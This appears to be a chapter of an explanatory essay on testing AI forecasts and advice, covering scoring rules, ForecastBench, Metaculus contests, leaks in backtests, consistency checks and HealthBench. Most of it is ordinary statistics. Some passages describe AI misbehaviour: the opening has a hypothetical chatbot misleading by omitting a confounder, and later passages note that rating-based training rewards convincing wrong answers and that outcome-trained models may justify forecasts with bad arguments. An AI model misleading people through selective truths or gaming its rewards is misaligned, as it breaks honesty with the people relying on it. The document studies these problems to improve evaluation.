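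A second chatbot could argue against the change by saying that crashes fell by 25% where the limit stayed at 30 and by only 20% where it dropped to 20. It could leave out that the towns that kept the limit at 30 had rebuilt their most dangerous junctions in the same year. Its claims would all be true as well, so both chatbots would score 100% while arguing for opposite conclusions, and the score could not show which conclusion is right. A low score would not show that a conclusion is wrong either, since a careless advocate can make false claims in support of a good policy.

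A checker could also look for missing facts, as Google's FACTS image test does with its lists of what a good answer must include. For the speed limit, the list would have to include crash trends in comparable towns and any other changes to their roads. This would catch what both chatbots left out, but somebody has to write the list, and supporters and opponents of a policy will often disagree about what belongs on it.

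## Forecasts scored by what happened

Suppose the two chatbots in the speed-limit example each gave a probability that the nearby town will have fewer than 35 serious crashes next year. The town's crash records would later show which chatbot had come closer, however persuasive either had been, and nobody would have to agree on which facts a fair argument should include. The records would not show whether the lower limit caused the result, but people who ask about the future often just want to know what will happen.

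### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by exaggerating. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the score they should expect is

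*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster says, and the term before it is smallest when *p* = *q*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% can expect a score of 0.16 if they say 80%, 0.20 if they say 100% and 0.25 if they say 50%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

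The plain difference between forecast and outcome, without the square, is not a proper score. The same person would expect a score of 0.32 for saying 80% and a better score, 0.20, for saying 100%. This rule would reward overconfidence, as human raters sometimes do.

### How little one outcome shows

A single outcome is weak evidence about a forecast. Suppose one forecaster says 80%, another says 60%, and the event happens. That outcome is only a third more likely if the first forecaster was right about the probability than if the second was. Someone who began by thinking each was equally likely to be right should now be about 57% sure that the first was.

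With many forecasts, one can check calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the events they give an 80% chance happen, about 30% of those they give a 30% chance happen, and so on. Ten forecasts are far too few to check this. If ten events each have an 80% chance, six or more will happen 97% of the time, but if the true chance is only 60%, six or more will still happen 63% of the time. With 100 forecasts, the two cases rarely produce similar counts.

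This assumes that the events are independent, which they often aren't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance of an AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year at 5%. In September, OpenAI released a solution to one of these problems, Navier-Stokes. Events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so this miss alone would prove little. However, the same forecasters had underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts count these misses as one error, because AI capabilities tend to advance together. Others suspect that the forecasters' usual method, which starts from how often similar things happened in the past, works badly for AI.

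Good calibration is also not enough to make forecasts useful. If 30% of the events in a set happen, somebody can say 30% every time, be perfectly calibrated and score 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 without reading a single question. A better forecaster might sort the questions into two equal piles, one where half the events happen and one where a tenth do, and say 50% and 10%. That forecaster is just as well calibrated but scores 0.17. In general,

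Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + *r*(1 − *r*)

where *r* is the share of events that happen, and discrimination measures how far the piles differ from that overall share. (Statisticians call discrimination "resolution", which has nothing to do with the moment when a question resolves.)

A Brier score therefore needs something to compare it with. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, without giving them web access or background information. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, always forecasting the overall share of yes answers would have scored 0.216. Four Claude models did better, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192, while a small Qwen model did worse, at 0.234. A score of 0.19 looks good next to the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, but it is only slightly better than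 the score from knowing how often the answer is yes. The systems that do well in forecasting contests search for news first.

### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known comparison between AI systems and superforecasters, a benchmark of the same name. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it, and each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program writes from templates using regularly updated figures such as share prices, interest rates and counts of armed clashes. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In a prediction market, people trade bets on an event, so if a bet that pays $1 costs 36 cents, the traders put the chance at about 36%. On the main leaderboard, forecasters see the market price along with the question.

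The 39 superforecasters in the comparison answered one set of questions in July 2024. AI systems have been answering new sets since then, and those questions may have been easier or harder. The benchmark therefore adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* For a market question, the difficulty is the market's own Brier score, which is subtracted from the forecaster's. If the market probability is 60% and the event does not happen, the difficulty is 0.36. A forecaster who said 50% scores 0.25, or −0.11 after the adjustment, and a negative score means that the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates the difficulty of each question and the skill of each forecaster together.

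The Forecasting Research Institute then converts average scores to a "Brier Index", on which always forecasting 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. A reader pointed out that the index isn't a proper score, because for a single question it depends on the plain difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards overconfidence. The institute agreed but said the leaderboard's ranking was unaffected. It averages the squared errors before converting them, so the conversion can't change the order.

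In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from the start-up Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. If this system were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were about 15%.

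"Indistinguishable" means only that the test did not find a difference. A figure of 15% could well also occur if the superforecasters were slightly better but too few questions had resolved to prove it. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It had expected parity later. Its *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* had earlier in the year extrapolated parity to May 2027, though with a range that began in April 2026.

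Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first openly named AI system to do so. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. Early rankings on that board may not last. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there in March 2026, but three had fallen below them by mid-April as more questions resolved, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*.

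### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it has a commercial reason to doubt that a machine can match them. But its reply to the July announcement, *Not So Fast*, makes points that anyone can check.

Its main criticism is that the human baseline has not been updated since 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, under time pressure and with little chance to update their forecasts, although earlier research had found that they do better in teams. Superforecasters working today, using AI to look things up, might well beat their 2024 scores.

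Each old forecast still has the same score on its own question, but the institute acknowledges that it is now less certain whether the difficulty adjustment can compare questions from 2024 with questions from 2026. The baseline also has an advantage because it is the median of a group, about eight people per question by Good Judgment's count, and a group's median usually beats most of its members. One reader of the institute's earlier article thought it unfair to compare a single model with a crowd, although Cassi's system is also a sort of crowd.

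A new round with superforecasters would resolve some of this uncertainty. The institute planned one for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December. Good Judgment has said that repeating the last round's format would only bring the comparison up to date. It wants a contest in which forecasts are updated continuously and decision-makers choose the questions.

It also describes many market questions as needing little judgement, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, or whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Such questions do have the advantage that nobody can argue about the answer afterwards.

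A more serious worry is that the models might be copying the market. The institute had reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the market price exactly. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times backtest, with controls against leaked information, in which an AI system predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions no better or worse than the market. According to the system's explanations, it relied heavily on market-based trackers.

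Good Judgment contrasts this with its superforecasters, who stayed at 100% before the September 2025 rate cut while the market was in the low 90s. When the cut happened, their forecast beat a 92% forecast by only 0.0064 on the Brier score. If the Federal Reserve had not cut rates, they would have scored 1, the worst possible score. Good Judgment says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, and that record would be much better evidence than one meeting.

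### What copying the price would score

A forecaster who repeats the market price adds no information but can still score well. In *The Copier Line*, forum user Dominus (August 2026) calculated how well, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions and ForecastBench's published scoring code.

The calculation starts from the difficulty adjustment. Because a question's difficulty is the market's own Brier score, somebody who submits the market price from the day forecasts are due gets an adjusted score of exactly zero. The index then adds back *C*, the average difficulty of all market questions, before converting:

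index = (1 − √(adjusted score + *C*)) × 100

In August *C* was 0.0769, so a score of zero became 72.3. The price that forecasters see with the question is ten days older, and its Brier score is 0.0076 worse on average, so copying it would score (1 − √0.0845) × 100 = 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored 70.9 or less on market questions, below the copier's score. The institute runs its own test models twice on the same questions, with and without the market price. They typically scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored higher by copying the price.

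Dominus then tested whether luck could explain each entry's difference from the market, using the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. For each entry, Dominus drew 2,000 random samples from its questions and measured how much its average score varied. Of the 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

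The correction is needed because each of the 527 tests had a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. Without it, about 13 entries would have appeared to beat the market even if every entry had been exactly as good as the market. Dominus used the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter threshold so that no more than about 5% of the reported differences are expected to be false.

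Dominus says the 442 forecasters lost to the price they were shown, but the adjusted score compares them with the newer price from the due date, which was not in the prompt. That is a reasonable standard for systems with web access, which could have looked it up. It is a little too strict for the rest, so the headline result makes the forecasters look slightly worse than they were.

Two entries came close to beating the market. Cassi's system had an average adjusted score of −0.0220 and the superforecasters had −0.0173. Tested alone, each would count as significantly better than the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less so for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out because it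 was doing well on these same questions.

The two differ by less than 0.005, and the uncertainty on each is more than three times that difference. Cassi's higher rank on market questions is therefore very weak evidence that it forecasts better than the superforecasters did, especially as only 57 of their market questions have resolved.

A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that a system copied it. One anonymous entry came within half a percentage point of the market on 67% of questions. But half of all market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and any sensible forecast on those will be close to the price. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one explained a forecast by writing, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

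Dominus also checked whether the mix of questions had made the superforecasters look better than they were. Forecasters tend to do better relative to the market when the market is unsure, so a set with many uncertain questions could favour them. Correcting for this improved the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006. This is some evidence that the comparison across years is not badly distorted, though the correction covers only one way the questions might differ.

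The published index is harder to compare across dates. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. The later questions were harder for the market, which raised *C* and lowered everyone's index.

Betting also tests whether a forecaster knows more than the market price reflects, with the advantage that traders can limit their bets to questions where they disagree with the market. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that the start-up FutureSearch let its AI bet on the prediction market Kalshi and gained 6% on $100,000 between June and September. A developer at another start-up, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second return is far larger but harder to interpret, because it was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and someone among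 so many traders was bound to do extremely well by chance. FutureSearch's 6% gain over a few months could also be luck.

### Professionals against bots at Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of the frozen baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how this worked between January and April 2026. Ten professional forecasters, chosen by Metaculus for their record on the site, answered 99 questions that the bots also answered. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it and see one another's forecasts. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

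Metaculus combined the ten professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another, mostly by taking the median forecast. It chose the ten bots by their results on the 198 questions that only bots had answered. Choosing them by the shared questions would have favoured bots that were lucky on those questions.

The score for a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened / probability the professionals gave to it)

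so zero means a tie and a negative number means that the professionals did better. The table gives the average per question, including the summer results from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Were the professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
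| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 is roughly what the bots would get if they gave the eventual outcome a 41% chance whenever the professionals gave it 50%. A score of −0.26 corresponds to 49.9% against 50%. The p-value for the summer was 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 94% of the time.

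The summer gap is much smaller than its margin of error, which is roughly six points in either direction, based on the p-value. A modest lead for either team would fit the data, but a lead as large as the professionals had in the spring of 2025 would not, so the bots have closed much of the gap. Good Judgment praised Metaculus in July for keeping its human comparison up to date, and noted that the professionals were leading "by a large margin". Metaculus published the spring results in September.

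The margin of error is wide partly because of the scoring rule. If the professionals give an event 10%, the bots give it 1%, and it happens, the bots lose 230 points on that question. That moves the average over 99 questions by 2.3 points, more than the gap in either 2026 season. Under the Brier score, the bots' penalty for the same mistake would be only 0.17 larger than the professionals'. A rule like the one Metaculus uses makes more sense when confident mistakes about unlikely events are especially harmful.

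Ranking people and bots individually makes the professionals look stronger. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. In the summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. Yet the two teams were nearly level in both seasons, so combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots more than the professionals, perhaps because a median removes the odd mistakes individual bots make. Combining helps only if the bots are good, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points in the summer.

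Most of these bots are purpose-built systems that combine several models and search the news in several ways. In the spring, the best bot that used a simple prompt and one model, GPT-5.1, came 18th out of 173. An ordinary chatbot's forecasts are probably less accurate than those of the leading bots, though the gap may be closing. In November, Astral Codex Ten estimated that general-purpose models were about six months behind the specialised ones.

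### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth, Hindustan Times reports. Jeffrey Liang developed the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat the bots of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. People had taken the top two places in the previous season.

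The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Entrants could change their forecasts as news came in, and those who stayed closest to the truth for longest earned the most points. These rules probably suit bots, which can recheck every question daily.

The Cup has only about fifty questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) points out that any such contest involves a lot of luck. The winner of a contest with hundreds of entrants is usually both good and lucky. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville similarly compares Cup results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests, although Preseen, the company he works with, had done well in them.

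A rank also depends on who else entered. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%. But most entrants answered only some of the questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, the bot was still 33rd, which is below the middle.

### Why the comparisons disagree

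An AI came first in the Cup, the best system on ForecastBench matched the superforecasters, and individual professionals still beat individual bots at Metaculus. These results are compatible because each contest compared different people under different rules.

| | ForecastBench | Metaculus professionals and bots | Metaculus Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Median of superforecasters from July 2024 | Team of ten current professionals | Anyone who enters |
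| AI | Each system separately | Team of the ten best bots | Each bot separately |
| Same questions for both | No | Yes | Yes |
| Market price or rivals' forecasts | Market price shown on half the questions | Professionals' forecasts hidden from bots | Varies by question |
| What earns a good score | A small squared error for the question's difficulty | A higher probability for what happened | Staying close to the truth over months |

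The Metaculus comparison is the cleanest of the three tests of whether AI has caught up with very good human forecasters. Both sides faced the same uncertainty, and Metaculus chose both teams before looking at their results on the shared questions. However, it compares teams and gives the bots much less time. ForecastBench has far more questions, but it depends on a statistical adjustment and on people who last took part more than two years ago. The Cup best tests how well forecasters follow a question as the news changes, but its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best.

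### What short yes-or-no questions miss

ForecastBench asks only yes-or-no questions, and a Brier score can't be worse than 1, however badly the forecaster misjudged the size of an event. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that this can hide a serious weakness. They gave about 30 models figures that had been growing faster and faster, such as measles cases early in an outbreak, and asked for a middle estimate and a range of likely future values.

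More capable models gave better ranges for measles two weeks ahead but worse ones at 16 to 20 weeks, because they had raised the top of the range to follow the growth and the outbreaks then faded. When Merrill and colleagues turned the same forecasts into yes-or-no answers and calculated Brier scores, the more capable models no longer did worse. The researchers found similar problems with house prices before the American crash and with prices during hyperinflation. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end Brazil's inflation but followed the trend anyway, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

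The models in these tests mostly had only numbers to work from, and Merrill and colleagues limited how long the models could reason. Telling the models that one series showed COVID-19 cases in a named country put the more capable ones ahead again, but naming the country did not help with hyperinflation. A system that reads the news might avoid many of these mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute, where all three work, has said it will add questions about ranges to ForecastBench, and nearly a third of Metaculus's spring questions already required numerical answers.

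Decision-makers often also want to know what would happen under each of their options. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the institute tested such conditional questions in about 2025, models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. These forecasts are also harder to check, because people can only observe what happens under the option chosen. If a city lowers its speed limit, for example, researchers can use crash records to score the forecast for the lower limit, but not the forecast for keeping the old one.

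The Cup's questions resolve within about four months, so its results are weak evidence about forecasts over several years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks people are still better than AI at those longer forecasts. Competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check this against outcomes.

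## Testing forecasts before the outcome is known

Live forecasting questions take weeks or months to resolve, and the most important ones can take years. To learn within days whether a new forecasting system beats the old one, researchers often use backtests. They choose a past date, ask the system to forecast later events using only information from before that date, and score the forecasts immediately because the outcomes are already known.

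Testing a model's forecasts on past events works only if the model has no information about the outcomes. This method also cannot test long-range forecasts, because the only events a model's training data does not cover are those since the data ended, usually less than a year or two ago.

### How later information leaks in

Training data is the most obvious way for an outcome to leak to a model. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's knowledge, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that these dates are approximate. GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing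 a visit. It is safest to test a model only on events that happened after its release.

Search engines also leak later information, even when they filter results by date. A website can replace a football match preview with a report of the match without changing the date on the page. The order of the results can reveal later events too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and asked for pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the pandemic began.

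The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in April 2026. A backtest run in 2025 includes only questions that have already resolved, and this one has because she died in 2022. It could not have resolved "yes" by 2025, so a forecaster given the test year can answer "no" with certainty, without any information about the Queen's health. If it would otherwise have given her a 30% chance, this deduction improves its Brier score on the question from 0.09 to a perfect 0.

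Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in this way. If such questions make up 10% of a set, a forecaster that would otherwise have averaged 0.2 on them improves its overall score by 0.02, which could easily change a ranking. Researchers can prevent this by keeping a question only if they could have confirmed either answer by the time of the test.

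Questions that a program writes from old news can give away their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers used such clues to answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions from the same set correctly.

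### Keeping later information out

Paleka and colleagues did not show that leaks had inflated any published score. In *FORECASTGYM*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured how large the effect can be. Starting on 14 September 2026, they used four commercial search services every two days to search for news on 150 open prediction-market questions, and saved the results. Models could later forecast from these results, which were all available before the outcome.

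For 60 of the questions, Tao and colleagues also repeated some of the searches after the outcome was known, using the search services' date filters. One of the four services had no suitable filter. Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from both the original and the repeated search results.

| Search results | Questions where they nearly stated the outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved while the question was open | 10% | 0.224 |
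| Serper, searched afterwards with a date filter | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, searched afterwards with a date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, searched afterwards with a date filter | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% in the first row came mostly from facts that were already public and from mistakes by the model that looked for leaks. Over all the settled questions, the market price scored 0.176, and the four main models, using saved results, did worse, with scores between 0.217 and 0.244. A date-filtered search was therefore enough to make a model that trails the market look far better than the market. When a backtest shows a model easily beating the market, a leak is a likely explanation.

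Saving results in advance requires somebody to start before the events happen. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes a system that can build a test afterwards. Models forecast the answers to its 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. They can search an archive of about 20 million news pages that a web crawler saved before that date, as well as the live web. Another model screens each web page without seeing the question or the answer, and withholds pages with later information or unclear timing. It withheld 16% of the pages it screened.

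Wang and colleagues had 3,087 pages screened twice, once with little reasoning and once with more. The quicker screening let through only 14 pages that the more careful one flagged as containing later information. But if both screenings tend to miss the same things, other leaks could have gone undetected. Comparing the live web with the archive, whose pages all predate the forecast, gives better evidence. Using the screened web instead of the archive raised scores by an average of only 0.9 points on the 100-point Brier Index, so leaks through the web cannot have helped much. However, the programs that wrote some of the questions had access to the outcomes, which may have affected the questions.

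### Whether backtests reproduce live rankings

Neither paper reports comparing its ranking of models with a live leaderboard. Their results suggest that the order of the leading models would be hard to reproduce. In ForecastGym, three of the four main models scored between 0.217 and 0.220, while switching the search service changed Gemini's score by up to 0.043. The order of the four models using Tavily's results did not correlate with their order using Exa's, though four models are too few to show much. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the top five models were within about 1.2 points of each other, and the weakest model was more than five points behind them. A backtest like this can probably separate strong models from weak ones, but not rank the strong ones.

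The two tests also produced different results when models were compared with the market. Every model scored below the market in ForecastGym, but the best three models in the other test scored slightly above it on 54 questions linked to Polymarket. Those models could run their own searches, while ForecastGym gave every model the results of the same prepared queries. With only 54 questions, the small lead could also be due to luck.

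Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) got a clearer ranking in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* from a larger backtest, which used 1,417 questions from October 2025 and web pages saved at the time. Claude Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.131 to 0.143 when the models did their own research, but Gemini won by 0.141 to 0.153 when both received the same research summaries. A model's rank therefore depends on whether the test includes searching, and a backtest can be expected to match a live leaderboard only if models have similar tools in both. They also noticed that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, seemed to have information about events after the forecast date.

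A ranking from a single period can also reward a lucky guess. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a test written in late 2024 with many questions about American politics in 2025. A forecaster that assumes one party will win the presidential election and bases all its other answers on that has roughly an even chance of an excellent score. Among many such forecasters, one that guessed right will probably come first. Repeating the test at several dates, with different major events ahead, would make it much less likely that a lucky guess decides the ranking.

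### Finding errors without the answer

A consistency test checks whether a forecaster's answers contradict one another, so it works even on questions that have no outcome to score yet, such as one about 2030.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.5. The forecaster should then consider 60 cents a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the event happens, and 50 cents a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. Somebody who sells the forecaster both bets collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens, so the forecaster is certain to lose 10 cents. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the other person could make a certain profit by buying both bets from the forecaster instead.

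Forecasting a 0.6 probability that an event happens and a 0.5 probability that it doesn't is contradictory, and it also worsens the forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better. The two forecasts score a total of 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 if the event happens and 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 if it doesn't. Changing them to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers these totals to 0.405 and 0.605. This improvement of 0.005 is small compared with the 0.2 difference that depends on whether the event happens.

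In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied consistency checks to chess, forecasting and legal decisions. For chess, they tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays better than any person. If the two sides swap positions and the turn also switches, the player to move should have the same chances as before, and Leela nearly always gave both versions similar scores. It did worse on positions without pawns, which can be rotated or reflected without changing either player's chances if castling is impossible. Its scores for equivalent versions differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of these positions, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

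In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, it estimated them at 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. A beginner who couldn't find the checkmate could still see that the two estimates conflict. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of inconsistencies by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

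A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often broke rules like this. For instance, some of their forecasts had sporting records getting worse from one year to the next, which is impossible.

In one of their legal tests, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to make bail decisions. The model was sometimes more willing to grant bail when a suspect had committed more crimes. Consistency tests are especially useful here because if a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed a crime on release. However, the rule that extra crimes should not help a suspect is a judgement about the law, not a law of probability, so people could dispute it.

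If a model fails one of these tests and the rule is right, at least one of the model's answers is wrong, but the test does not show which.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, compared models' consistency with their Brier scores on questions that had resolved. They used ten consistency rules and measured each violation by the profit that a bettor could guarantee from it. By this measure, an error of the same size is more serious near 0 or 1. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1. The pairs 0.89 and 0.01, and 0.5 and 0.6, both miss that total by 0.1, but the first pair counts as more than five times as bad.

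For some rules, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9. One of the best predictors of accuracy was a rule about conditional probabilities. If a politician has a 50% chance of being nominated, and a 40% chance of winning the election if nominated, then the chance of both should be 20%. Other rules predicted accuracy poorly.

A correlation this high suggests that consistency tests can help choose between forecasters before outcomes are known. But the comparison ranged from small models to much stronger ones, and a stronger model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. Two leading models may differ in accuracy without differing much in consistency. The researchers also tried forcing a model's forecasts to agree with one another. This fixed the kinds of contradiction they had targeted but not others, and it did not make the forecasts more accurate. They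 have published 3,000 tests based on questions about events up to 2028, so researchers will eventually be able to check whether the correlation holds for longer forecasts.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, made forecasts both more consistent and more accurate. They had GPT-5.1 forecast each ForecastBench question along with several related ones, and trained a smaller model to revise all the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them. Measures of inconsistency fell by 82 to 90%, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138.

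Greater consistency probably explains only part of the gain in accuracy, because the training also rewarded accurate forecasts directly. Simply averaging ten forecasts of the same question improved the score by 6.6%. The forecasts also relied on date-filtered searches, though these used a different service from the searches in ForecastGym. If one of the related searches returned a leaked outcome, the smaller model could have used it to correct the other forecasts.

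In the same study, a language model without the special training removed every inconsistency that the researchers measured, but made the forecasts 4% less accurate. A forecaster can be consistent and still wrong. For example, if one person gives a drought a 90% chance and no drought a 10% chance, and another gives the reverse, both pass the test. Failing a consistency test is therefore good evidence of an error, but passing one is much weaker evidence of accuracy.

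### Training on events that have resolved

Past events can also provide a reward for training. The model forecasts an event using only information from before it happened, and the reward depends on how much probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions. The model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 later Metaculus questions kept out of training. A version of Qwen3 seven times larger scored 0.211 without this training. The trained model's calibration error fell by half, which accounts for part of the gain.

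The test questions started in February 2025, two months before Qwen3's release, so the model might have seen some of the outcomes in its original training. This probably did not matter much, because before the extra training the model's forecasts were hardly better than always answering 50%.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by testing only on events from May 2025 onwards. They trained an even smaller version of Qwen3, mostly on about 52,000 questions written from news articles. For each question, a model has to give a short answer, usually a name or a place, and say how likely it is to be right. On 302 held-out questions, the trained model had a better Brier score than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times larger. Its forecasts about events up to 2028 also became more consistent.

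Leaks also matter in training. More than 40% of the questions the program first selected contained their own answers. Training on questions with such leaks made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

The choice of reward also made a large difference. Chandak and colleagues first gave a right answer with stated probability *q* a reward of 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one −*q*². On a hard question where the model is 5% confident, a right answer gets a reward of just 0.0975, so the model has little incentive to look for one. The model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding one point for every right answer reduced this to about 4% and made the model more accurate, without making its probabilities less honest.

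With human ratings, a model can earn a higher reward by making a wrong answer more convincing, as in the RLHF experiments. It can't do this when the reward depends only on its forecast and what happened. Nobody has to read the answers either, so this training needs very little human labour. But outcomes are a noisy signal. A model that rightly gives an event an 80% chance will still get a poor reward one time in five, and on yes-or-no questions bad reasoning often earns a good reward by luck. Outcomes also can't be used to score answers to questions that will never resolve, though people can still rate those answers.

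Both projects rewarded only the forecast, so a model trained this way could learn to give good probabilities but justify them with bad arguments.

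## Medical advice, doctors' ratings and patients' health

A patient's recovery is hard to interpret as a test of medical advice, because the advice is meant to change what happens. A rainfall forecast is much easier to test fairly, since it doesn't affect the weather. Medicine is still a useful case because researchers can compare what doctors think of an answer with how patients later fare.

Several steps separate an answer from a patient's health. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about a child's fever. Even if the answer is right, the parent or a clinician has to understand it and act on it, and the treatment has to make a difference to the illness. A doctor who rates the answer judges only the advice itself, and may not notice if it is wrong. The child's health depends on the answer and every later step, so a bad outcome doesn't show which of them failed.

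### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is the best-known test based on doctors' ratings. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 doctors wrote the grading criteria for 5,000 health conversations, most of them model-generated. The test has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each one adds points for something a good answer should contain or deducts them for something harmful. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria an answer meets.

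To test this judge, OpenAI had doctors make some of the same decisions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 verdicts. Usually only two doctors judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. OpenAI reported agreement of 55% to 75%, both between doctors and between doctors and the model. That is lower than a 22.5% disagreement rate suggests, probably because OpenAI calculated agreement differently.

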